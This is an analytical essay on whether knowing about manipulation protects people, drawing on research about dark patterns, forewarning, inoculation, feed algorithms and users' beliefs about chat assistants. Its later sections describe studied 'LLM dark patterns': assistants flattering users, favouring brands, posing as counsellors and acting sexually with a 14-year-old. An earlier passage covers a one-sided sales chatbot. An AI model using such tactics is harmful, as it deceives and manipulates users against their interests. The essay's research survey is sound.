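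An advertisement's label shows who paid for it but may not show what makes it work. Susser and colleagues imagine a psychiatrist whose ads appear only to people the advertiser suspects have depression, at the hours when they probably feel worst. These people could not learn about the timing from the word "Sponsored." Showing the same psychiatrist's contact details to everyone who visits a health website would be ordinary advertising.

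*Manipulation* (Noggle, 2025) lists flattery, along with nagging and emotional blackmail, as an example of everyday manipulation. Suppose an assistant calls a weak business plan brilliant and the user invests their savings in it. The user now has a false belief and too much confidence, so the trickery account would count this as manipulation if it doesn't require anyone to intend the result. Knowing that assistants tend to flatter would be of limited help, because the user would still have to work out which compliments they deserved.

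The one-sided argument is the hardest case. Suppose a solar company tells its chatbot to persuade visitors to buy panels. Everything the chatbot writes is true, but it never mentions that panels produce much less on a shaded roof. The visitor gets real reasons to evaluate, as in rational persuasion, but may still end up with a false picture. A barrister also argues one side, and few people would call that manipulation, because the jury knows the barrister's job and hears from the other side. Telling the visitor about the company's instruction would reveal the chatbot's job, but the visitor still wouldn't hear from the other side.

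### The argument from hiddenness

The argument that knowledge protects people by definition has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Manipulation must be hidden from the person it targets.
2. A person who understands an influence has uncovered it.
3. Therefore, an influence that a person understands is not manipulating them.

Susser and colleagues give the main reason it is appealing to think that knowing about manipulation ends it. Once people learn that someone is trying to influence them, they can take that into account like any other factor in a decision. They write that, strictly speaking, a manipulator succeeds only if the target is unaware of the scheme.

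Even if both premises are true, they show only that the influence is no longer manipulation. It may still work as well as before. For example, someone who sees through a sales pitch but buys the overpriced insurance anyway has still overpaid.

Klenk rejects the first premise and offers several examples of manipulation that isn't hidden. In one, borrowed from Gorin, a worker who wants a promotion openly drinks in front of a rival who is a recovering alcoholic, praises drunkenness and keeps offering drinks. The rival relapses and loses the promotion. In another, Marianne, a moderate Republican, has a folk theory that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir up emotion and loyalty to one's own side. She knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her, but she still comes away resenting the media and the left. Klenk invented Marianne, so her case can't show how often this happens,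 but an accurate theory could plausibly fail to protect someone in this way.

Klenk also objects that the first premise makes manipulation depend on the wrong person. If a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride, the premise implies that he manipulates the buyer only if the buyer doesn't notice, although he does the same thing either way. The premise also suggests that victims who could have noticed are partly at fault, and it may encourage governments to educate the public when they should restrain the manipulators.

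Susser and colleagues reply that open temptation and guilt trips are usually failed attempts at hidden influence. A defender of their view could add that when people can see an influence, either it leaves them no real choice and is coercion, or it leaves them a choice and they have acted on a bad reason. This argument works fairly well for the insurance buyer but less well for Marianne, because nobody has coerced her and she never chose to feel resentful.

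Noggle's more recent theory, that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake, explains why knowledge might not help. Trickery induces a faulty state of mind, while pressure induces weakness of will, which means acting against one's own better judgement. Learning the truth can correct a false belief, but a person who already knows they should put the phone down has no such belief to correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry leaves open whether pressure works this way.

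### Knowing a tactic and noticing it

The second premise equates understanding an influence with uncovering it, but people can miss a tactic they know about. Researchers have studied this with dark patterns, which are designs or conversational tactics that lead users to choices against their own interests. A common example is a box that is already ticked when the page loads.

*User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces* (2026) tested how well people could identify examples of dark patterns after being taught about the different types. Participants recognised several types in online shops but did worse with car screens, where they more often confused one type with another. A lesson may therefore help less on an unfamiliar kind of screen, although the car examples may also have been harder.

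People also can't notice manipulation in text they don't read. Participants interviewed for *SusBench* (2025) often dismissed dark patterns as fast as they could without reading them, and one described clicking the second option "by default reflex". This closes a pop-up but doesn't untick a box that was already ticked. Some had learned to avoid the tricks on websites they visited often, so practice may protect people even when they aren't thinking about manipulation. Earlier research described in *From Awareness to Action* (2023) found that users often sensed something was "off" but couldn't say exactly what.

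### A survey of people who recognise dark patterns

*I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* (Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known evidence that recognising manipulation isn't enough to protect people from it. In July 2020, the researchers surveyed 406 people in the UK, recruited online to match the population in age, gender and ethnic origin. Participants first rated how much they thought the design of websites and apps could influence them. They then looked at ten screens for 10 to 40 seconds each, nine with dark patterns and one without, and described anything that might influence their behaviour. The researchers then explained each trick and asked participants how likely it was to influence them and how acceptable it was, on a scale from −2 to 2.

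Of the participants, 59% correctly identified the dark patterns on at least five of the nine screens. Four of the screens show how little recognition and influence had to do with each other:

| Screen | Fully recognised by | Average influence | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hotel page warning that only two rooms are left | 84% | 0.39 | −0.39 |
| A button reading "No thanks, I like wearing lame clothes" | 71% | −0.85 | −0.22 |
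| A video service that starts the next episode by itself | 49% | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| An account page with hidden information and confusing wording | 16% | 0.36 | −1.17 |

Participants were about five times as likely to recognise the hotel page's tactic as the account page's, but just after hearing both explained, they rated the two as almost equally influential. The paper's title comes from a participant who felt aware of most manipulative practices but said that streaming and accommodation sites still influenced them.

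General awareness of manipulative design made no difference, on average, to how much influence people reported. People who strongly agreed that design could influence them did report more influence, but that isn't surprising, because the two questions are nearly the same. The awareness question measured whether people thought they were susceptible, not how much they knew about dark patterns, so the result is weak evidence that knowledge doesn't protect people.

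Recognition is a better measure of knowledge, and it did go with lower reported influence. Each additional pattern a person spotted lowered their total influence score by 0.58 points, after adjusting for age, education and other factors. The total adds up the ratings for all nine screens, so a person who spotted every pattern would average

0.58 × 9 / 9 = 0.58

points lower per screen than a person who spotted none, on a scale that runs from −2 to 2. That is a modest difference, and part of it could come from confidence, since people who are good at spotting tricks may assume that tricks don't work on them.

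Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues point out that they measured what people said about themselves, not what they did, so the survey can't show that anyone booked a room because of the warning. It does show that many people don't expect knowing about a tactic to be enough to protect them from it. If they are right, a tactic can still influence people who know about it.

### What a defender can still say

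Klenk suggests that supporters of the hidden-influence view could define manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence. The car salesman would then be manipulative whether or not the buyer noticed. But supporters would lose the argument that knowledge protects people, because the attempt would still be manipulation after it was uncovered.

A better reply is that the people in the survey hadn't uncovered everything. Susser and colleagues themselves write that telling someone they are a target isn't enough to neutralise manipulation. The person also has to understand who the manipulator is, what strategies they are using and why. A traveller may know that hotel sites use scarcity warnings without knowing whether a particular warning is true, or how much of their hurry comes from reading it. On this view, part of the influence is still hidden, so the traveller who feels manipulated while aware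 of the tactic isn't a counterexample.

This is a good answer to the survey, but few folk theories would provide that much understanding. It could also make the claim that understanding protects people impossible to test, if its defenders treat every failure to resist as proof that something was still hidden. They need to specify in advance what a person has to know, and accept the result if people who know it keep making the same choices.

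Some of those people may be content with their choices. Participants rated autoplay the most influential of the nine designs, and it was the only one they found acceptable on average, perhaps because they like not having to reach for the remote. *All in one stroke?* (2021), which draws on the same survey, suggests that raising awareness may suit designs people accept, but that designs they find unacceptable should be removed.

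### Three things to measure separately

An experiment on whether understanding protects people from manipulation has to measure whether they recognize it, what they choose, and whether they endorse that choice after being told about the manipulation. To measure recognition, researchers should ask what affected a decision before they hint that anything did, since people who know there is a trick will look for one. They should also ask people who were not shown a trick, because some will report manipulation anyway.

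Measuring a tactic's effect on choice also requires a comparison. Suppose 30 of 100 people choose a hotel from a plain list, and 50 of 100 choose it when a warning says only two rooms are left. The warning has an effect of 20 percentage points. If, after a lesson about such warnings, 30 still choose the hotel from the plain list and 48 choose it with the warning, the lesson has removed only a tenth of the effect, even if everyone who took it recognised the tactic. Behaviour can also change without better recognition. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), a timely alert made people comply less with an AI's dark patterns without measurably improving their ability to flag them.

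To measure endorsement, researchers can tell people what influenced them, who arranged it and why, and then let them change their choice without penalty. They need to offer the people who saw the plain list the same chance to switch and compare the two groups, because about 30 of the 50 would have chosen that hotel anyway and nobody knows which ones. If few people in either group switch, those who saw the warning may be happy with the hotel, or they may be defending a decision they have already made. Giving another group the same disclosure before they choose would help separate these explanations, since they would have no decision to defend.

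## Whether knowing about influence leads people to resist it

Most people in the dark-pattern survey recognised the hotel site's warning that only two rooms were left, yet on average they still thought it likely to influence them. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke had already explained how this can happen. In a 1994 article on what they called mental contamination, they argued that people can undo an unwanted influence on their judgement only if they meet four conditions. They have to

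1. notice the influence,
2. want to correct for it,
3. know which way it pushed them and roughly how far, and
4. have enough control over their response to adjust it.

Suppose Anna is expecting a baby and follows a parenting creator whose videos she enjoys. A manufacturer pays the creator to praise its pram. Anna would have rated the pram 6 out of 10 without the video, but after watching it she rates the pram 8.

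She may not connect her rating with a video she saw three weeks ago, which means she fails the first condition. She may remember the video but think the creator would have praised the pram anyway, so she sees nothing to correct. She may want to correct her rating but not know that the video added two points. Even if she knew that, the pram might still feel like the right one in the shop.

The third condition is harder to meet than it looks, because Anna has to guess how much the video added to her rating of 8 and subtract that amount. If she guesses 1, her corrected rating is 7, which is still too high. If she guesses 5, it is 3, which is further from her true opinion than her original 8. Correcting makes a judgement worse whenever the guess is more than twice the real influence.

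Wilson and Brekke found all of these outcomes in earlier experiments. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *overcoming bias* (2010), they report that making people aware of an influence sometimes removed it, sometimes led them to correct too little or too much, and sometimes changed nothing. One example came from priming, in which researchers bring an idea to mind before asking for a judgement. People who had been thinking about kindness tended to rate a stranger as kinder. Those who realised why kindness was on their minds often rated the stranger as less kind than they normally would. (Other researchers have since failed to reproduce some classic priming effects, so this is a better illustration than proof.)

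A folk theory can help with the first condition and perhaps the second. It seldom helps with the third, because Anna can't see the rating she would have given without the video, just as a user can't see what they would have thought after a different feed.

### What people know about persuaders

Also in 1994, the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model. In their model, a person facing a sales pitch draws on what they know about the product, the seller and persuasion itself. Friestad and Wright used the term "persuasion knowledge" for the last of these, a person's beliefs about the motives and tactics of people who try to influence them. People pick it up from friends, the press and dealing with salespeople, so it is much like a folk theory of selling.

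The model's best-known prediction is that an action's meaning changes for someone once they see it as a tactic. A customer may enjoy hearing that a jacket suits them until they learn that the shop assistant works on commission. Friestad and Wright thought people use persuasion knowledge to pursue their own goals, which doesn't always mean resisting. This customer may want a jacket and value the opinion of someone who sells jackets all day.

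People also tend to think persuasion works better on others than on themselves, which makes them less motivated to correct for it. Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested a way to counter this in three studies in 2002. They taught people to distinguish advertisements featuring a genuine expert from those featuring someone dressed up as one. Afterwards, people found the fake experts less persuasive and the genuine ones more persuasive, so the lesson improved their discernment, at least for this one tactic. The effect carried over to new advertisements and lasted beyond the laboratory session.

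In the third study, the researchers also showed people that they themselves were vulnerable. They referred them to their own reaction to an advertisement with a fake expert and told anyone who had found it even somewhat convincing that they had been fooled. Resistance was greatest after this demonstration. People who know about a tactic but believe it only works on others have no reason to use that knowledge.

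### Warning people before a message

The simplest way to give people persuasion knowledge is to warn them that someone is about to try to persuade them. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined experiments on such warnings from the early 1960s to the late 1990s. In each, people learned up to 15 minutes ahead that they would receive a message arguing against something they believed.

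The table shows the main results. The effect size d is the difference between two groups' average attitudes, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much attitudes vary from person to person. A positive number means the warned group was closer to the message's position.

| Comparison | Experiments | d |
|---|---|---|
| Warned and still waiting for the message, against not warned | 20 | 0.37 |
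| Warned and then given the message, against given it without a warning | 17 | −0.38 |
| Warned and then given the message, against given no message | 7 | 0.21 |

The second row is the evidence that forewarning works. If attitudes follow a bell curve, an effect size (d) of −0.38 means that about 65% of warned people end up less persuaded than the average unwarned person.

The message still seems to have moved warned people somewhat (third row), but the seven results varied so much that the true average could be zero. In a 1986 experiment by Fukada, with 31 people in each group, warned people ended up 0.85 closer to the message's position than people who received no message, and 0.54 further from it than people who received it without a warning. The message alone moved people by roughly 1.39 (0.85 + 0.54), and the warning removed about 39% of that (0.54 / 1.39). Other experiments had quite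 different results. In one by Dean and colleagues, warned people ended up further from the message's position than people who never received it.

In the first row, people unexpectedly moved towards the message before it arrived. They did so mainly when they expected it to come from an expert (d = 0.71) and hardly at all when they expected it to come from someone like themselves. The shift almost disappeared when the researchers said the message had been cancelled. Wood and Quinn's explanation is that people who expect to lose an argument agree in advance to avoid feeling gullible. Whatever the reason, a warning can briefly make people more likely to agree, so its measured effect depends heavily on when researchers measure it.

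Warnings worked well only when people cared about the subject. Six experiments varied how much people cared, mostly by telling students that a new university policy would start either soon or in several years. The warning had an effect of −0.92 when the subject mattered to people and −0.01 when it didn't. In three experiments, including two of those six, some people also did an unrelated task between the warning and the message, and the warning had no detectable effect on them.

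Both results make sense if warned people resist by thinking up arguments for their own side, since this takes effort and attention. But much commercial influence concerns things people don't care about deeply, such as which brand of phone charger to buy, and reaches them while they are scrolling past something else. These are the conditions in which forewarning did least. (The experiments involved essays and speeches, so it is a guess that the same holds for feeds.)

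This resistance may also be undesirable, because someone who thinks up arguments for their existing opinion will defend a mistaken opinion as readily as a sound one. If warned people were weighing the message more carefully, the warning should have weakened bad arguments more than good ones. Wood and Quinn found no significant evidence that the warning's effect depended on the strength of the arguments, though with 17 experiments they could easily have missed a difference.

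### From weak arguments to manipulation techniques

In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire tried giving people practice as well as a warning. His experiments used beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing your teeth. Some people read more reasons for the belief. Others read a weak attack on it and a rebuttal, which McGuire compared to vaccinating someone with a weakened virus. Komissarov (2026) explains in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* that the attack shows people they could lose the argument, and the rebuttal gives them practice in answering it.

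McGuire found that showing people a weak attack on a belief, along with a rebuttal, protected the belief better than giving them extra reasons for it. According to Komissarov, a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains confirmed that this method, called inoculation, works in many settings and can protect people even against arguments the treatment never mentioned. Inoculated people have already seen their belief challenged, which people who have read only supporting reasons may never have imagined.

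Newer versions of inoculation, also known as prebunking, teach people to spot manipulation techniques instead of defending a particular belief. Researchers made 90-second videos about emotional language, scapegoating and false choices between two options, and ran them as YouTube ads, which reached about 5.4 million users. Komissarov reports that people who watched the videos became better at identifying manipulative content. In the game *Bad News*, players learn the techniques by producing fake news.

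However, lessons like these might only make people warier. Signal detection theory, which began with radar operators in the Second World War, separates general wariness from better discernment. It measures discrimination as

z(share of false posts rejected) − z(share of true posts rejected),

where z converts each share into a distance along a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Here are two lessons with invented results:

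| | False posts rejected | True posts rejected | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 60% | 20% | 1.1 |
| After a lesson that improves discernment | 75% | 20% | 1.5 |
| After a lesson that only makes people warier | 75% | 34% | 1.1 |

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford describes how researchers came to disagree about whether inoculation makes people better at telling true news from false or only more sceptical of all news. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed other researchers' data on inoculation games and concluded that the games only made people more sceptical. In 2024, a separate team tested prominent interventions in its own experiment and also found that scepticism rose.

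*Re-examining the bad news game* reports that in a sample of more than 14,000 online players of *Bad News*, the tendency to call items false rose by 0.40 standard deviations and the ability to tell true items from false ones rose by 0.17, but the sample had no comparison group. In a smaller experiment with a comparison group and 198 participants in total, players' tendency to call items false rose by 0.47, while any gain in their ability to tell true from false was too small to distinguish from zero. The article's own test, which used true and false headlines from India, also found no evidence that this ability improved.

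Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) used more data and reached the opposite conclusion in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that inoculation games and videos both helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical or more credulous overall.

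This is the best evidence for inoculation, and it directly counters the criticism that inoculation only breeds distrust. Stafford finds it convincing in most respects but points out that all 33 experiments came from one extended research group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as false posts that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more experiments with the same flaw won't correct it.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* explains that the choice of test posts can make a general rise in suspicion look like better judgement. If people start out believing the false posts and doubting the true ones, greater suspicion improves their scores on the false posts, while their scores on the true posts have little room to get worse. The safest reading is that inoculation helps people with posts like those the researchers used, and that its effect on ordinary news is still uncertain.

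### Spotting a technique and judging what is true

People who get better at recognising manipulation techniques may not get better at telling true claims from false ones. Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in five studies with 7,286 people, reported in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*. Earlier experiments had mostly used made-up posts with no checkable claims. They instead used headlines based on real news, both true and false, and varied whether each headline was emotionally manipulative.

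As in earlier research, a video about emotional manipulation helped people identify it. But the video helped them tell true headlines from false ones only when the researchers added an accuracy prompt, which draws attention to whether things are true. The improvement came mostly from people believing more of the true headlines, so it wasn't resistance in the usual sense.

The video alone might fail because manipulative language can be as common in true headlines as in false ones. Suppose half of each use it. A person who spots it perfectly and rejects every headline that uses it will reject half of the true headlines and accept half of the false ones, which is no better than tossing a coin. Emotional language may be more common in false news stories than in true ones, and then spotting it would help, but a person would need to know how much more common it is. Anna has the same problem when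 she guesses how much the video influenced her.

Most studies in the wider literature have used the easier measurements. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* reviewed 42 studies, of which 31 measured how credible people found misinformation and only 12 measured how well they distinguished its credibility from that of real information. Thirty-five measured outcomes immediately after the lesson.

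Tests given immediately after a lesson probably overstate its benefits, because the effects fade. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) attributes the decline to people forgetting the lesson as they meet more propaganda. It also notes that inoculation has its strongest effects on how well people recognise techniques, which is correlated with resisting them but doesn't guarantee it. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* describes five experiments that followed 11,759 people over time and found that reminders can make a lesson's effects last longer. People therefore need reminders to stay protected, but few will go back for a second lesson.

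The gains can also be narrow. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports that one form of inoculation made people slightly better at judging false statements that argued for delaying climate action (an effect of 0.11 standard deviations), but made no detectable difference for the other three kinds of statement.

### Recognising a targeted advertisement

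Advertisers can tailor an advertisement to someone's personality, for example by showing a product at a party to outgoing people and during a peaceful evening at home to quiet people. In 2021, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues tested whether people could get better at spotting advertisements aimed at their own personality. In two online experiments with 828 participants, some people first filled in a short questionnaire about how extraverted they were. This raised their accuracy in identifying the advertisements aimed at them by up to 26 percentage points, even when the researchers didn't tell them their score. Reading a description of extraversion had no such effect.

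This result suggests why general lessons about advertising may not work well. People who read about extraversion learned which trait the advertisers were using, but they didn't think about how extraverted they were themselves. Thinking about their own level of a trait helps people notice when an advertisement plays on it.

The experiments measured whether people who had been told what to look for could recognise targeted advertisements. They didn't test whether recognising one made people want the product any less. There may also have been little influence to resist. Stafford quotes a 2025 meta-analysis of 41 studies by Perla and colleagues, which found that messages tailored to personality had negligible effects on behaviour. But advertisers can target people by much more than personality. A search for a cheap loan the day before the rent is due is more useful to them than knowing whether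 the person is extraverted.

### People who understand feeds

None of these experiments taught people about ranking algorithms. Most of the evidence on knowledge of these algorithms comes from surveys, in which researchers ask people what they know about feeds and what they would do, then check whether the answers are related.

In *When knowing more means doing less*, Chung (2025) surveyed 348 Americans aged 18 to 25 in May 2025. Respondents rated their own awareness and knowledge of how feeds filter posts, how users and algorithms affect each other, and the ethics and motives behind the algorithms. They also said how likely they were to seek out opposing views on social media and to act against misinformation, for instance by commenting to warn others, sharing contrary information or reporting the post.

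The table gives the simple correlations with algorithmic knowledge. A correlation of −1 means that one variable falls in a straight line as the other rises, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

| Attitude or intention | Correlation with algorithmic knowledge |
|---|---|
| Thinks social media content is accurate and balanced | −0.40 |
| Thinks the feed shows diverse viewpoints | −0.20 |
| Intends to act against misinformation | −0.23 |
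| Intends to seek out opposing views | −0.08 (not statistically significant) |

People who knew more were more worried about what they saw but less inclined to do anything about it. A regression that allowed for other variables gave standardised coefficients of −0.438 for trust in the content and −0.172 for acting against misinformation.

The link with action is modest. A correlation of −0.23 means that knowledge accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's intentions (0.23² ≈ 0.05), and with 348 people the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.13 and −0.33. The evidence for the claim about opposing views is weaker. Neither the correlation nor the regression found a significant relationship, so the claim depends on a structural equation model, which estimates several links at once. In that model, people who knew more thought their feeds were narrower, and people who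 thought this were less inclined to look for other opinions. This result depends on the model having the right links in the right order.

Chung acknowledges these limits. Participants answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether knowledge makes people passive, whether passive people have more time to read about algorithms, or whether something else explains both. For example, heavy users of social media scored lower on knowledge, and if they are also more likely to comment on posts, that could produce part of the simple correlation. The participants came from an online panel, and Chung didn't register the analyses in advance.

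By contrast, *The algorithmic knowledge gap within and between countries* (Chung and Wihbey, 2024) reports an earlier survey in which people who knew more about algorithms were more inclined to act against misinformation. The survey covered 5,432 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Mexico in 2021, and the pattern held in all four countries.

The surveys differ too much to show that people gave up between 2021 and 2025. The first covered adults of all ages, while the second covered only young Americans. The first measured knowledge with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether Facebook always shows every post from the people a user follows. The second survey's scale included ethics and motives, so a high score may partly reflect a critical attitude towards the companies. People with that attitude might well be less willing to do unpaid work on their platforms.

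The quiz has problems too, because someone who guessed every answer would get 4.5 right on average. Americans averaged 6.12, equivalent to knowing about 36% of the answers and guessing the rest, and South Koreans averaged 5.16, equivalent to knowing about 15%. The reported coefficients for action against misinformation are also hard to interpret, ranging from 0.07 in South Korea to 2.93 in the United States. Standardised coefficients rarely exceed 1, but if 2.93 means points of intention for each correct answer, two more correct answers would raise a person's intention by 5.86 points, which is impossible on a five-point scale. The direction of the link is probably more trustworthy than its size.

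The surveys are inconsistent about whether people who understand feeds act against misinformation. Most of their questions are also about helping other people, and a person who ignores a false post without commenting on it may still be well protected from it. The closest finding to a measure of self-protection is the correlation of −0.40 between knowledge and trust in what social media shows. But the question was about content in general, so it can't distinguish people who doubt the false posts from people who doubt everything.

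### Resignation and good reasons to disengage

Chung suggests that the explanation is algorithmic cynicism, a belief that nothing one person does will affect the algorithm. The idea extends work by Hoffmann and colleagues on privacy cynicism, in which people worry about their data but feel too powerless to protect it. Chung's survey didn't measure cynicism, so this remains a proposal.

In 2019, Nora Draper and Joseph Turow described a similar condition, which they called digital resignation, in which people want to control what companies know about them but feel that they can't. Draper and Turow regard this as a rational response to how little control people have, and they argue that companies encourage it, for example with privacy policies that few customers could understand. If they are right, teaching people how much data companies collect, without giving them anything effective to do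 about it, may deepen their resignation.

People can disengage for good reasons unrelated to despair. Arguing with strangers takes time and invites abuse, and most of the benefit goes to other readers. Some people may have stopped looking for opposing views on social media because they find them in a newspaper. Chung recommends that young people look beyond social media for information, but the survey asked about seeking other perspectives *while using social media*. Anyone who had already followed this advice could therefore appear disengaged.

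A user who understands ranking may have a reason not to correct a false post, because on a feed that treats comments as a sign of interest, the correction can help spread the post. Participants in the mental health workshops similarly feared that correcting a harmful claim might bring more such claims into their feeds.

But some people are resigned because they wrongly believe that no button works. They will not press "Not interested", although the tests on YouTube and TikTok showed that using it persistently can clear a subject from much of a feed. Someone who has disengaged for good reasons should still be willing to use a control that takes little effort, once they learn that it works.

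Surveys could distinguish these two groups by asking about commenting and reporting separately. People who understand that comments can spread a post should be less willing to comment on misinformation but at least as willing to report it, since a report can count against the post. People who have given up should be less willing to do either. Chung's measure combined commenting and reporting into one score, so a low score could come from either group.

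## How people understand chat assistants

Users of a feed see posts that other people wrote, so they mostly theorise about how those posts are selected. A chat assistant composes its own replies, usually in the first person, and people tend to explain it as they would a person they were talking to. They have views about what it knows, what it wants and whether it is on their side.

People's tendency to see chat assistants as humanlike may be partly instinct. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, suggest that humans evolved to detect other agents too readily, because mistaking rustling leaves for a lion is safer than the reverse. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) points out that companies also deliberately build assistants to imitate human behaviour.

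Many people lack words for how chatbots produce text. Interviewees in the United States and India for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* talked about "thinking" and "reading" instead. Because they had no other words, this language doesn't prove that they believe a chatbot has a mind.

People give more mechanical answers when asked directly. In *How do people think AI works?*, Mishra (2026) analysed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults. In the survey, 45% said that a tool like ChatGPT answers a question by looking it up in a database, 28% said it predicts words, 21% said it follows a script, and 6% said a human is involved. The database theory is less wrong than it used to be, because many assistants now search the web before they reply. But the model still composes the answer, and people who think it was looked up have little reason to wonder what shaped the wording.

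### An artificial human

People can see a chat assistant as humanlike and as a machine at the same time. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) used two weeks of diaries and follow-up interviews to study 24 adults who turned to general-purpose assistants for emotional support at least once a week. Twenty-two of them described the assistant as what the researchers call an "artificial human". They compared using it to role play, or to talking with a friend they couldn't see, and some thought that different versions had different personalities. They also described it as a machine that takes in content from the web and has no feelings, and some considered it objective.

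Part of the appeal was that the assistant wasn't human. Seventeen participants felt safer from judgement or gossip than they would with a person. One of them, April, reasoned that the system had no opinions, so it couldn't have one about her. In experiments by Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), people were less afraid of being judged after receiving support from an AI than from a human, which improved their well-being.

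But another participant, Astrid, made a different claim when she said that the assistant had no ideologies to impose on her. An assistant with no opinion of Astrid may still favour some kinds of advice over others because of how a company trained it.

Twelve participants, including April, worried that assistants flatter people and agree with them too much. Twenty-one said that they controlled the conversation or judged the answers for themselves, and 17 had learned to shape the replies through instructions and feedback. One trusted the assistant more because "I've told the AI how to respond to me". Such instructions do change the replies, but a user who has asked for encouragement may later mistake it for independent support. The assistant may also have instructions from someone other than the user.

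All 24 participants were frequent users, so the study includes few people who tried an assistant, distrusted it and stopped using it. It shows that people can combine these beliefs, but not how many do.

### Errors and apologies

A breakdown can abruptly change someone's theory of a chat assistant. Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, had 20 people use ChatGPT 3.5 and get meaningless replies. Those with a computer science background or long experience of language models treated the nonsense as an error, while novices thought the model was acting on its own. The assistant had seemed polite and soothing, but now some people found it alien, and to others it seemed like a person who might be hostile to humanity.

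The experts' theory was better for that purpose. But current models' mistakes are usually fluent, seldom gibberish. People who call every odd reply an error could also miss deliberate steering. If a shop tells its assistant to keep bringing up the house brand, an experienced user may mistake this for a quirk of the model. A novice might suspect a motive but attribute it to the software rather than the shop.

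People may respond socially even to a chat assistant's routine mistakes. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*. Apologies from ChatGPT predicted increased use the following week better than any kind of completed task did. The researchers think students found it rewarding to have a mistake acknowledged and repaired, as they would with a person. Frustration and repeated clarification predicted that students would stop using ChatGPT, which partly counts against another possible explanation, that the students who complained, and so received apologies, were the most committed.

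### Tactics that pass for help

People who expect an assistant to be friendly and thorough may not see flattery or padding as tactics. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Siren Song of LLMs* using "LLM dark patterns", which are manipulative or deceptive ways of conversing that steer users, intentionally or not, towards beliefs or choices they might not otherwise adopt.

The researchers identified 11 such tactics from earlier research and 482 reported incidents. For each tactic, they wrote a short scenario with two replies of similar length and tone, one using the tactic and one neutral. They then interviewed 34 regular users aged 18 to 29. The recruitment notice didn't mention manipulation, and the order of the replies was random. For each pair, participants said whether either reply felt manipulative or deceptive, which they preferred and who was responsible. If they noticed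 nothing, the interviewer explained the tactic before going on.

| Tactic | What the assistant did | Recognised by |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated intimacy | Played a Disney princess and became sexual with a 14-year-old | 31 of 34 |
| Brand favouritism | Added products and prices to advice about light and sleep | 31 of 34 |
| Simulated authority | Posed as a licensed counsellor | 29 of 34 |
| Padding | Gave a very long explanation of a simple coding bug | 19 of 34 |
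| Flattery | Gave an inflated estimate of the user's IQ | 17 of 34 |
| Undisclosed sources | Summarised an article from behind a paywall | 15 of 34 |

The overall recognition rate is unclear because the paper gives two conflicting figures, 310 of 374 cases (83%) and an average of about 7.5 of 11 tactics per person (68%). The six counts in the table add up to 142, so the higher figure would be right only if participants recognised the other five tactics in 168 of 170 cases. The higher figure may include people who agreed only after the interviewer explained the tactic, since the paper also gives two counts of people who recognised the flattery, 17 and 25.

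Participants usually noticed a tactic when it broke a social rule, served an obvious agenda or got in their way. They missed tactics that looked like ordinary good manners. In one scenario, a user says they have stopped taking their medication and feel they are on a spiritual path, and the assistant congratulates them. One participant found this "heart-warming". After reading the neutral reply, which advised talking to a healthcare provider, she began to wonder whether stopping the medication was a mistake.

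The participant could compare the reply with a second one, which a real user would not have. The interviewer had also asked participants to look for manipulation. For both reasons, the study probably overstates how often people would notice the same tactics in their own conversations.

Other participants focused on whether the assistant had answered the question and paid little attention to how. Some doubted themselves more than they doubted the assistant. One said of the flattering IQ estimate, "I would immediately assume that the AI is right". Such deference may be common. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025), a survey of Americans, found that 49% of those who used language models thought the models were smarter than themselves.

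However, not every miss was a failure of judgement. A long answer may be thorough, and someone who sees nothing manipulative in a summary of a paywalled article may disagree with the researchers. The results also don't include how often participants called the neutral replies manipulative, so we can't tell whether participants who flagged manipulation were good at recognising it or were generally suspicious.

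Participants' ratings of their own understanding of AI were not clearly related to whether they recognized manipulation. This is weak evidence that knowledge doesn't help, because the sample was small and people can misjudge what they know. Participants also rated only their understanding of how language models work, not of how a conversation can steer someone.

Participants sometimes preferred the manipulative reply even when they recognised the manipulation. This happened in 57 of the 310 cases that the paper counts as recognised (18%). Only one of the 31 people who recognised the product recommendations preferred them, compared with eight of the 25 counted as recognising the flattery. One described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

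### Whom people blame

Participants blamed different parties for different tactics. For the fake counsellor, 22 of the 34 blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. For a list of references the assistant had apparently made up, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. Six blamed users for being taken in by flattery. Some participants blamed nobody, and one suggested that a strange reply might be just a "technical issue".

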